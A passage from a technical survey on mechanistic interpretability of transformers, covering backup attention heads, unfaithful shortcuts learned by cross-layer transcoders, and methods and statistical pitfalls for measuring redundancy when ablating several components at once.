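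That success may not carry over to backups. In the either-or model, the method could mark a as important and let b vary freely, since the output stays at 1 as long as a is on. Marking both as important would raise the penalty without improving the output, so the method would probably mark b as unimportant.

Without a benchmark of planted backups, researchers tend to use the heads in the IOI circuit, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. Gong and colleagues scored their own search against the circuit's eight published backups. But those labels came from removing the same three name movers and applying an arbitrary cut-off. A high score therefore shows agreement with an earlier experiment, which is weaker evidence than recovering a known mechanism. A transformer built to match the formula in Gong and colleagues' proof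 would make a better test, because it would contain a dormant backup to find and an irrelevant twin to reject.

### A transcoder that memorises what the model does not

Researchers can also use models whose inner workings are known to test whether a dictionary reproduces a model's steps as well as its outputs. The steps may differ because, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace and often use different nonlinear functions, so they can carry out computations that the original architecture could not represent.

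Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The model to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data, the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and writes p:

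p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original model treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature can now replace three. Memorisation grew with the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The error shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, and the ordinary features stay off near p. At p, the memorised feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the model returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

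Olah's remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that gives how much each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty on the gap between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing this in full would take a very large amount of compute, but comparing how the two respond to small random changes gives an estimate with little compute. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left some ordinary features slightly distorted.

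Olah presents this work as preliminary and notes two limits. A transcoder could produce a misleading match by learning features that are barely active but have steep gradients. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model, where each neuron can help represent several features. If a feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian also contains small effects from the other features those neurons represent, and a good dictionary should leave those out.

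Olah also observes that an ordinary transcoder can differ from the original mechanism only to a limited extent, because it has to match the real model again after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can differ more, because its features can predict the output of an MLP several layers later without going through the steps in between.

### Two steps redrawn as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, tests what a CLT does with that freedom. The researchers set the weights of a small model by hand so that it computes

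(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLPs. The neurons in the first compute

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron, which is on only if both pairs differ:

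i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each respond to one of the four inputs whose answer is true. The other four detect a pair that does not differ and cancel the unwanted output. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data kept both steps, with second-layer features that read e, f, g and h.

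We can distinguish the two mechanisms by stopping the second MLP from receiving e, f, g and h. In the original model, i is then 0 for every input and the model fails. The CLT computes i directly from the inputs, so the same intervention would change nothing.

#### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

A CLT's penalty is low when a single feature writes to several layers, as in the earlier example of four features merged into one.

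We can work out the cost for the Boolean model with an invented lookup table. It has one feature for each of the 12 inputs where at least one pair differs, such as

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

which is 1 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Each feature writes everything that both MLPs should output for its input. Let every neuron's write have length 1, and set the constant inside tanh to 1.

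When both pairs differ, the faithful dictionary has three active features and a penalty of 3 × tanh(1) = 2.28. The table has one active feature, whose three concatenated writes have length √3, and a penalty of tanh(√3) = 0.94. Both dictionaries have a penalty of 0.76 when only one pair differs and zero when neither does. The average penalty over all 16 inputs is 0.95 for the faithful dictionary and 0.62 for the table. A per-layer transcoder could also merge its first-layer features, but it would still need a separate feature for i, which gives an average penalty of 0.79.

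The trained CLT did not find this table, which has the lowest sparsity penalty. It used about two active features per input, although only 1.25 of the original neurons are active on average. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a shortcut without losing accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty alone caused it. The second layer did empty completely once the penalty was strong enough, which supports the penalty as the cause.

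#### Objections to the toy model

One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it mispredicts new cases. Inputs other than 1 and −1 should produce such errors. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the invented table gives i = 0.

The researchers liked the idea but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as being right on new inputs. Two programs can multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and an account of the first would still be wrong about the second. The reader replied that only wrong predictions matter. The disagreement makes little practical difference for redundancy, because removing a part creates a new case, and a circuit with the wrong steps can lead to a wrong prediction about what happens when one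 of them is missing.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether it matters if the CLT does so. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

### Do CLTs skip steps in real models?

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. This fits the shortcut explanation, but in the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained with a shared budget, the middle layers received the most features.

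The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive contribution to the top next token came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily through the model. Different teams had trained the two types of transcoder, so other differences between them may also have affected the results.

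The per-layer graph and the CLT graph supported conflicting explanations of how Gemma continues one prompt. Given the MIT software licence text "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma continues with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the verb features at moderate strength changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart in the CLT graph, where the continuation traced back mostly to features in the first two layers and looked like pure memorisation.

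The verb features clearly can influence the output and are not specific to one licence, which is good evidence that the CLT graph left out something real. This does not settle how Gemma normally produces "sell", and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoders could instead have added a step that the model does not take. A reader objected that the case shows only one missed feature. The researchers replied that the loss favours such misses in general and that they were working on more cases.

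The task of predicting the year a war ended gives another check, because earlier work found neurons in GPT-2 small that favour end years later than the start year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on the same model and found features that clearly relate to the task. But some depended much less on the start year than the neurons did. The most influential one could promote 62 even after a start year of 1790. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, which may explain part of the difference.

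The most direct fix would be to penalise a feature's decoder vector in each layer separately, so that writing to N layers incurs N times the penalty. One reader who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would limit how many steps it can skip but would also split features that really persist for longer.

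### When merging layers is justified

Merging features across layers corrects double counting when several layers carry, amplify or share the work of one feature, as the chain of Copenhagen features seemed to do. But when a later layer uses the earlier result to compute something new, merging leaves out a real step. Good reconstruction is not enough to tell which case applies.

The researchers suggest two ways to tell the cases apart. One is to compare directions, because they reason that a layer writing at right angles to the later feature must be computing something else. This is less conclusive than they suggest, because Lindsey and colleagues found that many features change direction as they pass through an MLP. The other, the cut that exposed the Boolean shortcut, is a better test. If the later layer stops writing the feature without the earlier layer's result, it may be amplifying the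 feature or taking a further step. Only then does a change of direction help to decide between the two. Without that cut, a path in a CLT graph that skips a layer is not evidence that the layer did nothing.

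## Methods for intervening on several layers at once

Testing parts together is hard because there are so many possible sets. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Gong and colleagues removed each of them once, on 48 prompts, in a total of 2.9 seconds. At that rate, all 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes and all 487,344 triples 2.7 hours. Removing each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B once took three minutes in total, so its pairs would take about a day and its triples about a year on one GPU. No exhaustive search could reach sets as large as the eleven name movers and backups of the IOI task. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test, or use a measurement that summarises many sets at once.

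### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a known primary set and look for heads that matter more once it is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Put every head back, remove the whole primary set, and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate again and measure the change from step 3.
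5. Rank the candidates by how much larger the change is in step 4 than in step 2.

For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

score(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S present)

where E is the size of the change that removing u causes:

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², summed over all tokens i and averaged over prompts

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. A shift that all tokens share contributes nothing, and changes to very improbable tokens contribute little. The researcher doesn't need to say which answer is right.

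The number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. With 141 candidates and three name movers, the method needs 283 runs in addition to the run on the intact model. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and still miss interactions among three or more heads. The procedure took about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B.

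Gong and colleagues tested several rankings against the eight published backup heads. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| What the ranking uses | When it measures the heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate of that effect | Name movers present | 0.665 |
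| Correlation of the head's activity with the name movers' | Name movers present | 0.93 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Effect after removal divided by effect before | Both | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since even a gradient estimate does nearly as well when the researcher measures how much it grows between them. The ranking by correlation almost matches conditional co-ablation without removing anything. This result is consistent with the proof that intact-model scores can miss a dormant backup, because the proof covers only measurements of one component at a time.

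A score of 0.941 is less impressive when the ranking is used as a shortlist. About eight of the 133 candidates that are not published backups rank above a typical backup. The top 20 heads include six of the eight published backups.

The published labels came from removing the same name movers, so Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model, and found five. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single ablation because the researchers picked heads with small contributions.

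#### What the ranking needs and what it misses

The researcher has to supply the primary set. An incomplete set is enough on the IOI task, where the score was 0.94 with one name mover and 0.97 with two. Wrong members do more harm than missing ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When Gong and colleagues used a different group of heads as the primary set, the score was 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads and 0.36 with the induction heads.

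If two backups can each fully replace the primary set, removing the primary set and only one backup has no effect, because the other backup compensates, as in the three-way either-or model. A researcher can add the highest-ranked heads to the primary set and repeat the search, but in this case no head would rank clearly above the rest.

E also ignores the direction of the changes because it squares them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of −0.359 for head 2 in layer 11 in the intact model and +0.237 without the name movers. If E measured only the difference between the two names, this head would score 0.237² − 0.359² = −0.07 and rank near the bottom, even though it is the strongest case of a changed role.

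### Testing whether a head carries the repair

A head can matter more after a removal without having responded to it. For example, it might write exactly the same vector as before while the final normalisation gives that vector more weight. To check for a real response, Gong and colleagues remove the primary set and hold the head at its output from the intact run:

repair(u) = lead with S removed − lead with S removed and u held at its normal output

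Holding the head fixed reduces the answer's lead further if the head's response was supporting the answer, and makes no difference if the head had not changed.

| Eight heads held at their normal outputs | Further fall in lead | Published backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Published backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top of conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effects after the removal | 0.03 | 1 |
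| Most correlated with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top of the gradient estimate | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads with the largest effects after the removal contribute almost none of the repair, because most of them were already important before it. A large fall from holding heads fixed doesn't identify backups either. The gradient estimate picked none of the published backup heads, yet holding its picks fixed caused a larger fall than holding the backups fixed. Its picks could include heads that normally work against the right name.

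The score predicts repair only weakly on other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues measured how much repair each head carried for four kinds of primary set, with three prompt formats each, and compared this with the scores on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). The mean was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the heads that detect a repeated name. A high score is therefore a reason to run the freezing test on a head, but it can't replace the test.

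Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from their ranking, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the published backups. They describe the match as close, but the two leads differed by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads. The whole output distributions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 for their heads and 0.47 for random ones.

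In the tests on eight other models, the method had no clear advantage over choosing heads by a gradient estimate on the intact model. Averaged over model families, removing the ten heads the method chose did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, and removing the ten chosen by the gradient estimate did 6.9 times as much.

### Patching in both directions

Conditional co-ablation requires a primary set. Chen and colleagues search for either-or paths without one by combining noising with denoising. They start from the fact that a circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate to reproduce the model's output. For its removal to destroy the behaviour, the circuit must include every branch of each OR gate but needs only one input of each AND gate. A search for the smallest circuit will therefore miss OR branches under the first standard and AND inputs under the second.

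Their remedy is to run an existing circuit search in both directions:

1. Run the search with noising.
2. Run it again with denoising.
3. Adjust the cut-offs so that both searches keep about the same number of connections.
4. Combine the two lists, and label each connection by which search found it.

The method takes roughly twice as much computation as the original search, whatever the size of the model. To check the labels on GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing the second did considerably more damage.

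In tests on three tasks with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined search had found more of the alternative routes. The combined search also gave more consistent results. In circuits of 1,000 connections on the IOI task, the average number of differences between repeated runs fell by about 90 for EdgePruning and 22 for ACDC.

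The combined circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefit hard to demonstrate, but their account predicts this result.

Denoising alone would not be enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it gives near-zero scores to the IOI heads that detect a repeated name, because these heads matter only when others are active at the same time. Comparing a component's noising and denoising scores takes just two runs, but even a clear sign of redundancy doesn't identify the substitute.

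Even the combined search can miss a backup that changes its output when the main part fails. Head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small contributes 0.07 directly to the lead in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Denoising copies the head's output from the intact run, so it would restore 0.07, not 0.21. The method works best for alternatives that are all fully active in the intact run.

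### Correcting gradient estimates

Patching components one at a time is already too slow for the largest searches. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together, using

estimate = (corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient of the score at the clean value)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes with the component's value, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant. Computing the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then actually patches the highest-ranked components to remove false positives.

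Real effects that the estimate ranks too low are harder to catch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common causes, one of which is saturated attention. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, small changes hardly affect that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect the head. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after that.

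The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when later layers compensate for the removed component. Suppose removing a component directly lowers the score by 1.00, and a later layer's response raises it by 0.95, so the score actually falls by 0.05. If the gradient estimate of that response is about 5% too high, the two terms cancel and the estimated effect is zero.

Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output fixed. In a 12-layer version of this example, blocking the compensating layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any other layer gives 0. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by 11, one less than the number of layers. The result is 0.09, so the method no longer misses the component.

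In tests on Pythia 12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most underestimated neurons. Two of the three largest corrections were for neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if later layers had cancelled most of their contribution. The benefit shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the exact cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

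GradDrop doesn't correct the underestimate that compensation causes in ablation itself. Kramár and colleagues judge their estimates by how well they match real single-component patching, so a perfect estimate would still assign zero effect to a part whose loss other parts fully compensate for. The separate results for each blocked layer may be more useful for studying redundancy than their average, because a jump in the estimated effect when one layer is blocked suggests that this layer compensates.

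Gradients can also speed up conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and used the growth in ordinary attribution-patching scores to identify the backups, with a ROC-AUC of 0.911. Using growth in GradDrop scores raised this to 0.938. The attribution-patching version needs only a few forward and backward passes instead of 283 runs, but it requires a score for the right answer and can miss a response that mostly changes other tokens.

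#### Compensation inside one attention head

Compensation also occurs between the positions a single head attends to. The head's attention weights always add up to 1, so if two positions hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.5, removing one gives the other a weight of 1. This leaves the head's output the same, but removing both positions would change it.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found cases in every input they examined where removing the two largest attention scores together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average number of these cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers adjusted the gradient to approximate the joint effect and built this adjustment into a method called GIM.

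GIM did significantly better than other methods on most tasks and models by one measure of circuit quality, and about as well as an existing gradient method by another. Its adjustment deals with positions competing for one head's attention, so it does not by itself reveal a second head in a later layer that would take over if the first were removed.

### Averaging over many sets

Another approach is to remove random sets of components and estimate each component's average effect. Kramár and colleagues put each component in a set with probability p, patch the whole set, and repeat. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Each run provides information about every component, and the estimate is unbiased if components don't interact.

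When parts do interact, the result depends on p. In the either-or model, removing a matters only if b is also removed, which happens with probability p, so a's expected score is p. In the serial model, removing a matters only if b is still in place, so the expected score is 1 − p. When the sets are small and p is 0.01, redundant parts look useless and serial parts look essential. At 0.5, both have the same expected score. Measuring at two values of p would distinguish them, because a redundant part's score rises with p and a serial part's falls.

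The Shapley value is the average of these scores over p from 0 to 1, which is why it is 1/2 in both models. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou (2020) that applies this kind of average to parts of a network. Calculating the Shapley value exactly for 144 heads would require testing 2¹⁴⁴ sets, about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers have to sample. One random order of removal takes 144 runs and gives one measurement per head. On average, half of the other heads are already missing at each measurement, and with that many missing the model may no longer be able to do the task.

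Aghilar and colleagues report a unique, a redundant and a synergistic part for each component instead of averaging. In their example, a model detects whether an odd number of three inputs are on, and each input scores 0, 0 and 1/2. Because the scores are identical, they do not show which components act together. A researcher also has to find the sets in which a component's gain is smallest and largest, which is the original search problem.

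The redundant part has no agreed definition. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) proposes a related method and lists this ambiguity among its limitations. It also argues that a decomposition must start from the effects of interventions, because how often values occur together isn't enough to separate redundancy from synergy.

### Freezing, path patching and windows of layers

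The remaining methods require the researcher to choose which parts to intervene on. They can give very different numbers for the same component because they measure different things. Suppose head a adds 1.0 to the lead, and a later head b adds 0.2 when a is present and 0.9 when a is missing. No other component changes its contribution when a is missing.

- Removing a lowers the lead by 0.3. This is what the model loses if a fails.
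- Removing a while holding b at its normal output lowers the lead by 1.0. This is what a itself was supplying.
- Hiding a's output from b alone raises the lead by 0.7. This is how much a was holding b back.
- Removing both lowers the lead by 1.2. This is what the two heads supply together.

All four results are correct. A claim that a "barely matters" is true only as an answer to the first question.

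The third test is path patching. It is possible in a transformer because a researcher can give one component an altered version of the residual stream and leave the others with the original. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections between heads in different layers, not counting those that involve MLPs, so researchers usually trace back from a few important heads instead of testing every connection. Testing connections one at a time also has the same problem as single ablations, because a signal may reach its destination by two routes when either is enough.

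A path effect, like the effect of patching a whole component, can depend on whether the researcher starts from the clean run or the corrupted one, so researchers should report which they used.

Removing a window of neighbouring layers tests more broadly whether the model needs anything that happens there. It requires few tests, since a 28-layer model has only 25 windows of four layers. Each test accounts for copies within the window but not for any outside it. Removing whole layers would also do much more general damage than blocking only certain attention links, which is what Khan and colleagues did.

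Kramár and colleagues describe narrowing down large groups by patching fixed blocks of components, then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects. This works when the components' effects add together. If a block matters because it contains two parts that are each enough on their own, testing its members one by one will again show no effect. A block can also look unimportant because its members push the answer in opposite directions.

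### Changing a feature in every layer it writes to

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) suggest which writes belong together, so a researcher can change one feature in several layers without searching for the right combination. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the obvious method, subtracting the feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs, can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP output in both layer 2 and layer 3, but layer 3 writes it only because it reads layer 2's output. If a researcher subtracts 1 in layer 2, layer 3 stops writing the feature. Subtracting 1 in layer 3 as well then takes that layer's output to −1, which partly reverses the feature instead of removing it. Over many layers, the error can become large.

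Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a new activation for the feature.
3. Use the feature's decoder vectors to calculate what the MLP outputs in that range should become.
4. Run the model again with those MLP outputs fixed at the calculated values and attention patterns fixed at their normal ones.
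5. After the end of the range, let the MLPs recompute their outputs.

In the example, both writes become 0, as intended. But fixing the MLP outputs also prevents any compensation within the range. If layer 3 would have compensated by writing 2 instead of 1, constrained patching would not show it.

#### Where to end the range

Intervening on a short range of layers leaves later writes in place, but a long range blocks the responses the researcher wants to observe. A range that covered every layer would hold every MLP output fixed, so the experiment could not show how the MLPs respond.

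Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and later that make the model more likely to say "A", "DA" or "DAG". They expected the effect of reversing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range of layers was extended further, because the later features could no longer respond.

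For each group of features, they report results for the end layer that suppressed the answer most. This is reasonable for checking whether a link exists, but it overstates the typical size of the effect.

They also usually set features to the opposite of their normal value instead of to zero, because removal alone often changed the output too little. One feature that promotes "A" had a minor effect at −1 times its normal value and a clear effect at −5 times. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Backups would produce this pattern, but so would missing features or a range of layers that ends too early. The result at −5 shows that the feature can influence the answer, but it is weak evidence of how much the model would lose without it.

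An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range as their inputs change. It includes knock-on effects, but only those the CLT predicts, and errors build up as the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing particular links in a graph.

#### How well the predictions hold

For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which altered the last digit but left the tens digit the same. The routes run in parallel, but they aren't backups for each other because each supplies a different part of the answer.

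The broader test of links between features covered each feature's own layer and the next two, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, and gave a rank correlation of 0.72. They also note that components inactive in the normal run could compensate for a removal and weaken its effect. The high correlation suggests that this was too rare to change the ranking much, although backup heads could not compensate because attention was fixed.

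The local replacement model's predictions get worse with distance from the layer that was changed. One layer after the change, the squared error in its response was already about 40% of the size of the response. In later layers, errors in the size of the response became very large, and were worse for larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for the direction of the response. Their errors in size were lower after one layer but built up slightly faster.

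Most of the compute goes into training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), before any intervention. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Each test after that takes about one run of the model.

A researcher could look for redundancy across layers by removing a feature from a short range of layers, holding attention fixed, and checking whether later MLPs write the same content again. The researcher could then extend the range by one layer and repeat the test. If the content keeps returning, later layers can produce it without the writes already removed. Repeating the test with attention free to change would let backup heads respond too.

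### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | Which parts matter more once a known set is gone? | Two removals per candidate | Needs the primary set; misses backups that cover for each other |
| Holding responding parts fixed | How much of the loss do their responses make up? | One run per part or group | Cannot separate a backup from weaker opposition |
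| Noising with denoising | Which connections are alternatives, and which need each other? | About twice an ordinary circuit search | Backups whose normal output is nearly empty |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Which parts would have an effect if patched alone? | One backward pass per layer | Dormant backups |
| GIM | Which parts matter once competition for attention is allowed for? | A modified gradient calculation | Backups in later layers |
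| Random sets and Shapley values | What is a part's average effect over many sets? | Many runs, shared by all parts | The average can hide whether parts are redundant or serial |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | How does a part's value vary with what else is present? | Grows with the number of sets tested | Does not name the partners |
| Path patching | How much passes along one connection? | One run per connection | Signals with a second route |
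| Removing a window of layers | Does the model need anything in these layers? | One run per window | Copies outside the window; general damage |
| Constrained patching of a CLT feature | What follows if a feature changes across a range of layers? | Training the CLT, then about one run per test | Responses within the range and changes in attention |

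## Statistical mistakes in measuring redundancy

Most of these methods end by comparing quantities, such as the damage from removing two heads together and the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Even when the experiment runs as intended, the comparison can suggest redundancy where there is none or miss real redundancy.

### The scale can create an interaction

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right answer's logit is 4 higher than the wrong one's. Two parts of the model each contribute 2 to that difference, and removing one doesn't change the other's contribution.

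| | Lead (logits) | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts present | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| One removed | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Each removal lowers the logit by 2 and removing both parts lowers it by 4, so the interaction in logits is 0. In probability, the single effects add up to 0.20, but the joint effect is 0.48. In loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability), the single effects add up to 0.22, but the joint effect is 0.67, about three times as large. A researcher who looked only at probability or loss would report redundancy between two independent parts.

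This is a ceiling effect. Probability can't rise above 1, so near the top a large change in logits barely moves it. The floor at 0 has the opposite effect. If the lead starts at 0 and each removal again lowers it by 2 logits, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.119 after one removal and to 0.018 after both. The single effects now add up to 0.76, more than the joint effect of 0.48, so the same parts look like two steps in a chain. A mix of easy and hard prompts can therefore give almost any interaction in probability.

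Measures of the change in the whole output have a similar problem. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two independent parts each cause the same small change, together they produce about four times the divergence of either one alone, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences. Gong and colleagues also use a squared measure, but they apply it to one head's own effect before and after a removal. If the parts are independent, that effect stays the same, so their score is zero.

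When redundancy is perfect, neither single removal changes the output but the joint removal does, so the interaction is positive on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs. When redundancy is partial, the result can depend on the scale. Removing the IOI backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 with the name movers present and by 1.02 without them, but a scale that stretched the gaps between large logit differences could make these two effects equal. The logit difference is usually the safest choice because it is nearly linear in the residual stream. Researchers should name their scale, explain why effects should add on it, and check that the score can fall further after the first removal.

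### What the replacement values add

Every ablation replaces what it removes with something else, and the harm from the replacements can grow faster than the number of parts replaced. For example, this harm might rise with the square of the distance between the model's internal state and its normal one. If two replacements each push the state by 1 in the same direction, each does 1 unit of harm alone, but together they push it by 2 and do 4 units of harm. The 2 units beyond the sum of the separate harms look like redundancy, but they would appear even if the removed parts had carried no information.

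Optimal ablation reduces this harm by using the constant that does the least damage on average. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the values it might take, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best single value.

Replacements other than optimal ablation also add a lot of excess damage when sets of components are ablated. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits of 1,000 connections and ablated everything outside them. The best circuit's departure from the full model was 62% smaller with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% smaller than with resample ablation. The hand-made IOI circuit also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer to the full model than the hand-made one. Under the other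 methods, automated searches found smaller circuits that were about 85% closer.

A better replacement can also sharpen localisation. Li and Janson corrupted the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, then restored windows of five attention layers at the last token. With random noise as the corruption, the best window recovered 20.2% of the probability of the right answer, and the windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant instead, these figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

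Optimal ablation can overstate the joint effect of removing several heads if the researcher reuses the constants from the single removals, because the best constant for a head removed alone may not be the best when its backup is also missing. The researcher should fit new constants for each set. The constants can also overfit the prompts used to fit them. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the component's average output, adjusts the constant on training prompts, and keeps the version with the lowest loss on separate validation prompts.

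Two baselines sometimes disagree because they remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give an example in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny compiled transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections is used only for each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation inserts the value from another prompt, where the position is the same, so the connection can be left out. Three automated searches had seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used resampling, while the reference circuit they were scored against assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit also assumed resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

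Neither replacing a part's output with zeros nor resampling it is the right baseline for every claim. Ahmad and colleagues used their dose scale to show that the common ablations also remove uncontrolled amounts of signal. A study that removes several parts together should replace each part the same way in the single and joint runs, unless it fits optimal constants, and should repeat the comparison with a second kind of replacement.

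### Ablation and retraining can disagree

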